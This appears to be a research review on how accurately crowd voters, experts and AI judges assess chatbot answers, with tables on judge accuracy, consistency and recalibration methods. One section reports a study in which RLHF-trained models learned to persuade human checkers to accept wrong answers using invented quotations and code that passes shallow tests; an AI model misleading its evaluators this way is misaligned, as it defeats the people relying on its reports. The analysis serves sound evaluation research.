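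Taken literally, 52% would mean that Arena's votes match careful judgement no more often than a coin flip would. That is hard to reconcile with the 73 to 83% agreement that Chiang and colleagues found, even allowing for newer and more evenly matched models. The figure could still be accurate if it includes cases that Surge AI's readers would have called ties, or if the sample leaned towards difficult battles.

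Surge AI published two examples in which voters preferred a clearly wrong answer. One answer placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. The other claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, which is almost twice as large. Voters could have caught the second error in a minute with a calculator, so both examples seem to reflect voters' lack of effort. Surge AI also says that visitors skim for two seconds before voting, but it gives no measurements to support this.

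### Judging just outside one's own field

Even specialists who take their time often disagree. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts, four with doctorates, to rank long, referenced reports that AI systems had written to answer computer science research questions. The experts ranked three reports at a time, taking 45 to 50 minutes per ranking. Two experts gave the same verdict on a pair of reports only 55.0% of the time. In most disagreements, one expert called a tie and the other preferred a report. Counting these cases more leniently raised agreement to 82.9%.

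Experts who spent most of an hour on three reports still disagreed with each other on 45% of the pairs under a strict rule for ties. Surge AI's 52% disagreement rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that voters were careless.

Hwang and colleagues also found that experts agreed less when the systems were closer in quality. Expert judgment is therefore a less reliable standard for checking votes on the strongest chatbots, which tend to be similar.

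Hwang and colleagues then tested how much it matters whether a question falls within an expert's exact specialty. In one condition, experts judged reports on existing questions within or near their field. In the other, they wrote questions about topics they knew intimately, often from their own research, and judged the answers. The experts then saw cases where an AI judge had disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant, along with the judge's reasons. In both conditions, they insisted on their own verdict in 15 to 17% of these cases. They switched to the AI judge's verdict more often on the existing questions, and more often called the difference a matter of opinion on the questions they had written.

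Mostly the same people took part in both conditions, so differences in general education can't explain the result. The likely reason is that people are easier to persuade when they know a subject only fairly well. But the study has no answer key, and some of the experts who were persuaded may have been right to change their minds. The samples are also small (60 pairs of reports in one condition and 75 in the other), and the questions differed between conditions.

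Arena's voters write their own prompts and can be in either position. Trying harder may not help voters who know enough to follow an answer but not enough to contradict it.

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at how readers miss errors. Three academics in communication technology rated four chatbots' answers to 23 prompts over three rounds, and two other researchers analysed the ratings. The chatbots included Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT running GPT-4o. The raters tended to reward long answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or didn't exist. One rater marked down a complete answer because it was "too brief".

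In the last round, raters had to report errors in answers to trick questions about things that don't exist. One prompt asked what had changed in a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini's answer correctly stated that there is no such charter and then listed changes anyway. None of the three raters reported the contradiction, which they could have spotted by reading carefully, without any expertise.

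Oliveira and colleagues describe readers who check less as answers get denser and the work more tiring. Their study is too small to give an error rate, and they did not collect votes between pairs of answers. It does suggest that effort and ability are hard to separate in practice, because someone reading 1,500 words on bus passengers' rights may be able to check each claim and still not do so.

People can also misjudge tone. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares crowd workers with experts in rating supportive conversations. In 48% of the conversations where experts considered a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker read it as validating or understanding. Individual workers may err less often than that, since if three people had rated each reply, an error rate of about 20% per person would have been enough to produce the 48% figure.

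### Answers known to be wrong

Answer keys avoid the problem of experts who disagree. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers that the researchers could check independently. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard method of training a chatbot to produce answers that people rate highly. Usually a reward model, like the one in Arena's AutoEval, supplies the scores. The researchers wanted to know whether this training makes a chatbot's answers more accurate or only more convincing.

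The study used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the choice was correct. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could write tests and run it. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. Each group judged answers from a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which.

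| Task and source of training scores | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers accepted as right, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, scores from ratings of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, scores from Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, scores from two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first reading experiment, readers were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

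A lack of effort doesn't explain the change. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet they made more mistakes. Before RLHF, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a programmer wrote. After RLHF, they could pass all three to five of the programmer's tests and still fail the more thorough ones in the answer key. The later programs were also harder to read, so the programmers relied more on testing. In the reading task, the later arguments contained fewer contradictions and backed wrong choices with invented quotations and statistics that looked authoritative.

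However, the readers had only three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. With more time, they could have spotted some of the errors they missed. The programming result is better evidence of limited ability, since the students could run the code and still drew wrong conclusions from their own tests.

These figures also don't translate directly into Arena votes. Wen's participants saw one answer at a time, while an Arena voter sees two. If the answers contradict each other, even a voter who knows little about the subject has a reason to check.

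In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious flaws in how Wen and colleagues had trained the models (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer. The model that supplied the scores didn't see the passage. In those conditions, a chatbot can learn to sound convincing but not to be right. The code also cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that the students found hard to read.

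Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment that used scores from Arena votes, but with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original setup had produced no improvement. They didn't repeat the other two experiments or any of the human judging, and they accept that optimising for human approval can reward misleading answers.

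Their criticism undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models this misleading, but most of the evidence about people still holds, because participants did accept up to 70% of the wrong answers they were shown. Those answers came from models with an unusual incentive to bluff, so the rate is probably higher than it would be for mistakes by a normally trained model of similar strength.

### Frontier models on hard prompts

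Most of these checks cover old or weak models. Chiang and colleagues used models from 2023, Wen and colleagues used ones with seven billion parameters, and the models in RSI Arena were far from the frontier. SciArena comes closest to testing current models on demanding questions. By January 2026 it included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and its users asked about their own areas of research. But it ranked 47 models of very different strengths, and Zhao and colleagues didn't report whether wrong votes were more common when two of the strongest were compared. Hwang and colleagues tested commercial research systems such as OpenAI's, but they recorded only preferences and not errors.

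No published study appears to measure how often voters choose the wrong answer when frontier models compete on hard prompts with known answers. Arena's expert prompts would be a natural place to look, and votes on them did separate the models of late 2025, but no one seems to have checked those votes independently.

Extrapolating from the 9% on SciArena or the rough 13 to 22% on Arena in 2023 to fill the gap would be a mistake, because a vote can go to a wrong answer only if at least one answer is wrong, and that happens less often as models improve. If two models each answer 70% of prompts correctly, independently of each other, exactly one of them is right in 42% of battles. If voters pick the wrong answer in one of five such battles, 8.4% of all votes go to a wrong answer over a right one. If two stronger models are each right 95% of the time, again independently, exactly one is right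 in 9.5% of battles. Even if their remaining errors are so subtle that voters can only guess, only about 4.8% of all votes go to a wrong answer over a right one. The share of wrong votes almost halves, even though voters can no longer tell which answer is right.

An audit of frontier models therefore has to pick out the battles in which one answer is wrong and report voters' error rate for those alone. This is feasible for programs with thorough tests and for maths problems whose answers a computer can check. In medicine, law or current research, someone has to recognise the error first. SciArena's reviewers, all researchers themselves, couldn't do so for about one vote in nine.

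## Where do AI judges lose track, and do people lose track in the same places?

Specialists struggle to check answers outside their own field. An AI judge has learned from medical, legal and scientific text, and it processes every answer to the end, so it might catch errors that voters skim past. But it also has gaps in its knowledge, often the same ones as the chatbots it judges.

### Why an AI judge has a ceiling

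Imagine a judge that works out its own answer to a question and marks another model's answer correct if the two match. It accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one, and it rejects a right answer when its own is wrong. The accuracy it reports for a model is therefore

judged accuracy = true accuracy + S − M

where S is the share of questions on which the judge and the model give the same wrong answer, and M is the share on which the model is right and the judge is wrong.

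Suppose that the judge gets 80% of questions right, and that when it and the model are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Same wrong answer (S) | 9% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Model right, judge wrong (M) | 5% | 14% | 20% |
| Judged accuracy | 64% | 79.6% | 80% |

The judge overrates the weaker model by 4 points. It also scores a model that is right 90% of the time almost the same as one that is always right, because it marks both down for correct answers it can't produce itself. In the two-weight model of a vote, its sensitivity to quality falls to nearly zero above its own level.

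*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents the overrating in real judges. Each judge tended to inflate the scores of models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The inflation was largest for models from the judge's own company or family.

Real judges can do more than match answers. A proof or a program may be easier to check than to write, and a judge that sees two contradictory answers has a reason to look for the mistake. A judge can therefore sometimes assess answers to problems it couldn't solve itself. It can also misjudge a problem it would have solved correctly alone, if a fluent wrong explanation misleads it.

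*CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, shows both kinds of error with recent models. People and two AI judges marked the same answers. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of the rejected GPT-5.5 answers. Each judge also rejected 25 to 29% of the answers that were valid but different from the expected one, compared with about 5% of the answers that people had labelled "correct".

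Judges may also favour text for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which judges recognised and preferred their own writing. Later work linked this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, not only to which company's model wrote it. Familiar wording then sways judges as formatting or tone sways voters, and should matter most when the judge can't tell which answer is right.

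### Accuracy on pairs with a known better answer

JudgeBench (2024) tests AI judges on pairs of answers to maths, coding and other tasks, labelled to show which answer is correct. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on 350 of these pairs in March and April 2026. They also compared the judges with human experts on MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer people preferred.

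| Judge | Correct on JudgeBench | Agreement with people on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.1% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 84.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5% | 81.0% |

Guessing would get half of the JudgeBench pairs right. GPT-4o, from 2024, got two-thirds right, while the best judges of early 2026 rarely made mistakes. Norman and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have made them less accurate.

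The top accuracy figures may be slightly too high. Norman and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 96.4% accuracy on evenly split pairs should give a kappa of about 0.93, but its reported kappa is 0.84, below Claude Opus 4.6's 0.88. The accuracy figures probably leave out some pairs that the judge called a tie.

Weaker judges also became less consistent on hard pairs. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, the typical judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench.

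In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 mostly open-weight judges on several benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was right on 93.5% of JudgeBench pairs and 94.4% of pairs from RewardBench 2, a newer test. The second score is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Kohli (2026) points out in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, AI models supplied the labels for several RewardBench 2 categories. On IF-RewardBench, which tests whether judges can identify the answer that follows instructions better, Kimi K3 scored only 73.8%, and the average judge scored 54.7%, not far above guessing.

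The near-perfect JudgeBench scores don't show that AI judges can evaluate today's strongest chatbots. The answers in JudgeBench come from models of 2024 or earlier, so a 2026 judge is usually much stronger than the models it is judging, which is the easy case in the matching example above. A fairer test would use the mistakes of current frontier models, which are presumably subtler, but there appear to be no published results from such a test for the flagship models released since spring 2026.

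Judges do much worse on items that divide people. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GLM-5.3 was right on 98.0% of the items on which people nearly agreed and 62.3% of the ambiguous ones, and most of its errors on the ambiguous ones came from being too lenient. Asking for less reasoning made almost no difference. Adding many worked examples to the instructions raised the judges' accuracy on ambiguous items from 61.8% to 66.3%, but lowered it on clear items from 98.1% to 93.6%. Some of the apparent errors on ambiguous items may be reasonable verdicts, since people disagreed about the right label.

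### Length and formatting

On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and a judge's verdict, at most 0.010 for each of the 21 judges. This is reassuring but odd, because longer answers are often better, so even a fair judge should show some correlation. Norman and colleagues warn that they tested only one set of instructions.

Cao and colleagues ran a harder test with 286 pairs from RM-Bench in which the better answer is plain and the worse one is more elaborate and more heavily formatted. Kimi K3 chose the plain answer in 83.6% of pairs, and the average judge did so in 65.1%. Mistral Small chose it in only 29.7%. A judge that ignored presentation and couldn't tell which answer was better would score about 50%, so Mistral Small must have been following presentation. Kimi K3's errors could come from style or from subtle mistakes it missed.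 It's hard to tell which, because Cao and colleagues didn't test the same judges on pairs with equal formatting.

### Seventeen runs of the same Arena-Hard comparison

A leaderboard also needs a judge that gives the same result when asked again. Yorke (2026) tested this in *Behind Aggregate Scores* on the 500 coding and maths prompts in Arena-Hard 2.0. The answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini were fixed, so only the judge could vary.

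GPT-4.1 judged every pair in both orders under eight sets of instructions. Each set used either Arena-Hard's usual criteria or criteria that put accuracy first, required either reasoning before the verdict or the verdict alone, and either described the task as coding assistance or left it undescribed. Yorke ran each set twice and the default a third time, all on one day in October 2026. The temperature was zero, which should make the model choose its most likely output every time, although the outputs of company-hosted models still vary a little.

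| Instructions | Score for GPT-4.1 mini (0–100) | Outcomes that differ from the default | Outcomes that change on an identical rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.4 | – | 21.2% |
| Task description added | 53.9 | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Accuracy first | 53.0 | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| Verdict only | 49.4 | 41.6% | 5.6% |
| Accuracy first, verdict only | 49.5 | 46.6% | 2.0% |

Rerunning the default instructions changed the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) on one prompt in five. The overall score moved by only about a point because the changes largely cancelled out. Between the first two default runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. Only 26.4% of the prompts had the same outcome in all 17 runs.

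Most changes were moves into or out of a tie, and the judge reversed the winner on only 2.0% of prompts in a default rerun. Of the prompts that the judge had scored as exact ties, 43.4% changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% of those with a clear winner. On the tied prompts, either the two answers were about equally good or the judge couldn't tell which was better, and Yorke's design can't distinguish between these explanations.

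The verdict-only results show that a consistent judge isn't necessarily a good one. Without reasoning first, GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict, but its share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. It may have missed differences that it could find by working through the answers, although this version also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors. Norman and colleagues found a more extreme case in Qwen 3 8B, which was among the most repeatable judges they tested but strongly favoured one position on the screen and was right on only 64.5% of JudgeBench pairs.

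Replacing the judge had a larger effect than rerunning it. In an earlier test in May, Yorke found that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same overall score as GPT-4.1 but a different outcome on 38.3% of prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a score about four points lower and a different outcome on 35.0% of prompts. Agreement between different judges, measured by kappa, was 0.44 to 0.55, compared with 0.76 between identical runs of GPT-4.1. The May comparisons used single runs with somewhat different settings.

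These rates probably overstate the instability of typical comparisons, because Yorke chose two models with nearly equal scores. On a leaderboard, the instability has much the same effect as deleting a few votes on Arena. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models in the three default runs, because its neighbours' scores were so close. The study has no answer key, so it doesn't show which instructions or judge gave the best verdicts.

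### Better judges don't agree more with people

OpenAI's judges improved from 66.7% on JudgeBench with GPT-4o to 81.2% with GPT-5.4, but their agreement with people on MT-Bench barely changed, going from 83.2% to 83.6%. All 21 judges in the Norman study agreed with people on 79 to 85% of pairs, and even Llama 3.3 70B, which did poorly on JudgeBench, came close to the top.

Arena votes show the same pattern at a lower level. Cao and colleagues compared their judges with 1,000 ordinary votes and 449 votes on expert prompts.

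| Judge | Correct on JudgeBench | Agreement with ordinary votes | Agreement with expert-prompt votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.5% | 64.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.9% | 64.5% | 63.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.3% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.9% | 59.1% | 59.0% |
| Mistral Small | 61.7% | 59.4% | 55.7% |
| Average of all 21 | 73.2% | 60.4% | 59.6% |

Kimi K3 beats Mistral Small by 32 points on JudgeBench but by fewer than 5 on either set of votes. The average judge agreed with voters about as often on expert prompts as on ordinary ones. The margins of error are about 3 points for ordinary prompts and 4.5 for expert ones, so the differences among the top judges may be due to chance.

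Agreement of 64% could mean several things. If we again assume one better answer per pair and independent mistakes, a judge that is right with probability j and a voter who is right with probability v agree with probability

jv + (1 − j)(1 − v)

If Kimi K3 is as accurate on Arena prompts as on JudgeBench (j = 0.935), voters are right about 66% of the time. But the two would also agree 64% of the time if voters were right 85% of the time and the judge only 70%. This is plausible for questions that depend on the user's own situation, which the judge can't see. It's also possible that many pairs have no better answer, and the voter and the judge just have different tastes. We can't tell which explanation is right from agreement figures alone.

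### Why matching the majority proves little

Some studies find that an AI judge agrees with people more often than people agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 as a judge of research reports written by an AI system. Fifty people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise each compared one pair of reports, with five people judging each of the ten pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68% of verdicts, while two experts agreed with each other on 58%. It also matched the experts' majority verdict on eight of the ten pairs.

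The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%. Even if more data confirmed the gap, the judge could agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without having better insight. Suppose each expert has a 70% chance of choosing the more popular report in a pair. Two experts then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A judge that always chooses the more popular report agrees with a single expert 70% of the time, because it adds no random disagreement. The measured figures of 58% and 68% are close to those in this example.

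This calculation doesn't assume that the popular report is the better one. If 70% of readers fall for the same convincing mistake, a judge that always falls for it has the same agreement figures but is wrong every time.

Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, with 288 online participants and 50 pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics. Two participants agreed on which argument was more persuasive only 56% of the time. GPT-5 mini matched the majority's choice on 72% of the pairs. The majority is a reasonable standard here because an argument is persuasive if it persuades people, though it would be a poor standard for the correct dose of a drug.

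### Nine judges, two independent votes

A panel of judges would correct for individual mistakes if the judges made them independently. Kohli tested whether nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, could tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

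To measure how far the judges' errors overlap, Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between every pair of judges. The average correlation, φ, goes into a formula from survey statistics that gives the number of effective votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges. If φ is zero, nine judges count as nine votes, and if φ is 1, they count as one. The measured correlation was 0.391, so nine judges gave 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would never exceed 2.6.

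All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority verdict was correct on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and on another set of sentences the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. Kohli repeated the test on RewardBench, a set of paired chatbot answers closer to a leaderboard's task. There, the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent votes and was right on 92.7% of pairs, compared with 95.5% for the best judge.

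Using judges from different companies didn't help much. The two judges with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456, perhaps because they reason in similar ways.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) suggests that mixing frontier and open-weight judges can partly offset the errors judges share. On RewardBench, the error correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers, but 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. More effective votes don't guarantee better verdicts, though, because a judge that picks at random also makes independent errors but adds no information.

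In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found another kind of shared error. They compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and writes no text. On the errors Jev made with the most confidence, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. On all seven sets of items with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with human raters. Different grading conventions may explain some of this gap. On six of the seven sets, Jev and all three language models gave lower marks on average than people did, and the human raters may have followed unwritten rules that the judges were not given.

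AI judges can share many mistakes and still disagree about facts. When two judges in the Cao study chose different winners, they agreed on how the two answers differed 85.9% of the time, on average across 87 traits. They agreed only 66.0% of the time on which final answer was more correct and 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy.

### Do judges miss the errors that people miss?

AI judges and people find some of the same items hard. On *CulturalRiddles*, two people disagreed about whether an answer was correct in 27% of cases where the two AI judges disagreed, but in only about 3% of cases where the judges agreed. In Kohli's data, items that split the human annotators also tended to split the AI panel, although the correlation was only 0.30.

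The judges also shared mistakes that few people made. On the 179 items where at least 80% of Kohli's annotators chose the same label, the nine judges still amounted to only 2.67 effective votes. In half of the cases where all nine judges erred, they wrongly chose "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of items. A person without special expertise could correct these errors by reading the two sentences and seeing that they don't conflict.

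Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. This comparison favors people because Kohli simulated the ten annotators by drawing from the 100 labels each item had, and treated the most common label as correct. If most people misread a sentence, their mistake counts as the right answer.

The evidence from *CulturalRiddles* and from Rao and Callison-Burch's graded scales has the same problem. These studies define an error as a departure from what people chose, so they count a mistake that judges share with most people as a success and can find only the mistakes that judges don't share.

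Finding where voters and AI judges make the same mistakes requires votes and AI verdicts on pairs of answers where the correct choice is known. Suppose voters choose the wrong answer in 20% of such pairs and the judge does so in 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 2% of pairs, and a disagreement between them is a useful warning. If the judge errs only where voters also err, both are wrong in 10%, and comparing its verdicts with the votes would catch none of its mistakes. No published study appears to have measured this overlap on answers from frontier models.

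### Voters, experts and AI judges side by side

The table compares the three kinds of rater. Cells marked "data" rest on measurements, some of them small or old, and cells marked "inference" rest on reasoning alone.

| | Crowd voters | Experts | AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Data, 2023 models only: students' re-checks imply that voters chose the better answer in roughly 78 to 87% of battles | Data: SciArena's reviewers couldn't judge 17 of 150 votes because they didn't know the subject well enough | Data: 64 to 96% correct on JudgeBench (Norman and colleagues), at most 74% on IF-RewardBench (Cao and colleagues) |
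| Attention | Data: the RSI Arena researchers discarded nearly a quarter of votes as too quick or noisy | Data: 45 to 50 minutes to rank three research reports | Inference: a judge processes the whole text every time, but may not use all of it |
| Style weight | Data, 2024 votes: one standard deviation of extra length was worth 43 rating points | Data, three raters only: academics rewarded long answers with many references | Data: judges chose a plain better answer over a formatted worse one in 30 to 84% of pairs (Cao and colleagues) |
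| Consistency | No data on the same voter judging the same answers twice | Data: two experts agreed on 55 to 58% of pairs of research reports | Data: GPT-4.1 changed 21% of outcomes on an identical rerun (Yorke) |
| Independence of errors | Data, paid annotators: ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, an estimate that misses mistakes most people share (Kohli) | No data | Data: nine judges are worth about two votes (Kohli) |
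| Cost | Inference: little per vote, but separating two models 10 points apart takes about 9,500 decisive votes | Data: roughly a quarter of an hour of specialist time per research report | Data: about 0.04 to 0.4 cents per verdict with small 2026 models (Rao and Callison-Burch), about 2 cents with GPT-4-Turbo in 2024 |

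## Can human votes still correct an AI-judged leaderboard?

A panel of AI judges can't easily correct itself, because its members share many of their errors. Developers therefore check the judges against an outside measurement, called an anchor, which is nearly always human votes from Arena. The judges need correcting. In September 2026, for example, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Recalibration means adjusting a judge, or the leaderboard built on it, to match the anchor more closely, which is an improvement only if the voters are right.

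### Choosing a judge and removing the effect of length

The simplest method is to test several judges and keep those that agree best with people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) did this with 54 judges. The scores of 36 judges correlated with human scores at 0.80 or more, and 27 of those judges reached the top tier after a further test with Cohen's kappa. Four judges, including Llama 3 70B from 2024, agreed with the human raters clearly more than the raters typically agreed with each other.

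But a judge can agree closely with human raters and still often choose the wrong answer, as the closely related Llama 3.3 70B did in tests by Norman and colleagues. A developer who chooses a judge by its agreement with raters may therefore get one that reproduces their preferences without reliably picking the correct answer.

Developers can also keep a judge and subtract a known bias. The best-known case is AlpacaEval, an older AI-judged leaderboard on which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model. The judge liked long answers, and models could gain many places by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) corrected for this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by fitting a formula to the judge's verdicts:

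P(m beats b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ·L + d)

θ_m and θ_b are the strengths of the tested model and the baseline, L is the scaled difference in length between their answers, φ is how strongly length sways the judge, and d accounts for the difficulty of the prompt. Setting L to zero then gives an estimate of how often the judge would have preferred the model if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

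The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to game. A version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. But in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the corrected win rate of a small Llama 3 model still ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed.

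Dubois and colleagues also found that correcting for answer length raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Since voters favour long answers too, the better match suggests that the judge had favoured them even more. The correction used no Arena data, but Dubois and colleagues used Arena to test whether it had worked. They call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that internet users may focus on surface features.

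### A few votes to correct many verdicts

A more general method uses a small number of human votes to estimate how far the AI verdicts are off. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Suppose an AI judge has given verdicts on N battles without votes and on n other battles that people also voted on, where N is much larger than n. The corrected estimate of the human win rate is

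θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

Here f is the judge's verdict (1 if model A wins, 0 if it loses), X̃ᵢ is a battle without a vote, Xᵢ is a battle with one, and Yᵢ is the vote. The first term is the judge's average verdict over the large set. The second term, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, is the judge's average error on the battles with votes.

Suppose the judge prefers A in 40.1% of 10,000 battles, and that on 1,000 other battles it prefers A in 40.1% while voters prefer A in 45.0%. The rectifier is the judge's rate minus the voters' rate on those 1,000 battles, or −4.9 points, and subtracting it from the judge's 40.1% on the larger set gives a corrected estimate of 45.0%. The method needs no assumptions about how the judge works, and the estimate has no systematic error, as long as the battles with and without votes come from the same mix.

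The 95% interval around the estimate is

θ̂ ± 1.96 √(s²_{f−Y}/n + s²_f/N)

where s²_{f−Y} is the variance of the judge's errors and s²_f the variance of its verdicts. With an accurate judge, the interval is narrower than one based on the votes alone. With a judge that often disagrees with voters, it is wider. To prevent this, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) added a weight λ between 0 and 1 in *AutoEval Done Right*, a paper written with systems like Arena in mind. At λ = 1 the estimate uses the judge's verdicts fully, and at λ = 0 it ignores them. Statistical software can choose the λ that gives the narrowest interval.

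How much this helps depends on how often the judge and the voters agree. On ordinary Arena votes, Kimi K3 matched the voter 64% of the time. In the example above, the 1,000 votes alone give an interval of ±3.1 points. Adding the verdicts of a judge with 64% agreement gives ±3.8 points without λ and ±3.0 with the best λ, about 0.25. With that λ, the 10,000 verdicts narrow the interval as much as about 70 extra votes would. At the 83% agreement typical of MT-Bench, they would narrow it as much as about 640.

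The best λ falls as the AI judge and human voters agree less. The judge therefore gets the same low weight for catching errors that voters miss as for missing errors that voters catch.

### Corrected towards the voters

The formula for a vote as the sum of two pulls shows what recalibration does to a wrong ranking. As before, answer A is better but plainer, so Δq = 1 and Δs = −1. Suppose the judge is barely sensitive to quality (a = 0.1) and strongly swayed by style (w = 0.5). It then prefers the better model in σ(0.1 − 0.5) = 40.1% of verdicts. Voters who are equally insensitive to quality but less swayed by style (w = 0.3) prefer it in σ(0.1 − 0.3) = 45.0% of votes.

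Fitting the judge to these voters moves its figure from 40.1% to 45.0%. The leaderboard then matches Arena exactly, but the better model still loses. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Case | Judge before | Voters | Judge after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and voters both insensitive | 40.1% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Same judge, sensitive voters (a = 1.0, w = 0.3) | 40.1% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
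| More sensitive judge (a = 0.5, w = 0.3), insensitive voters | 55.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% |

When voters are sensitive, recalibration puts the better model first. In the last row, it turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. This case has become more plausible as AI judges have improved, since the best choose the right answer on most JudgeBench pairs.

Length control can in principle avoid the problem, because it removes the style term instead of copying the voters' style term. If style consisted only of length and the judge's w fell to zero, the better model would win σ(0.1) = 52.5% of verdicts, a lead of 17 rating points. But a developer who checked this result against Arena would find the two models in the opposite order there, and would probably conclude that the correction had gone too far.

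Newer methods are tailored to Arena and explicitly aim to estimate human preferences. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to a site that chooses which models to match based on earlier votes. It sets a separate λ for each pair of models and gives more weight to votes on pairs the site rarely matches. In synthetic experiments, this cut evaluation costs by up to 53%. The paper also proves that a site with an imperfect judge must keep sampling some human comparisons at random. The judge only makes the estimate more precise, since "human preferences define our target of inference".

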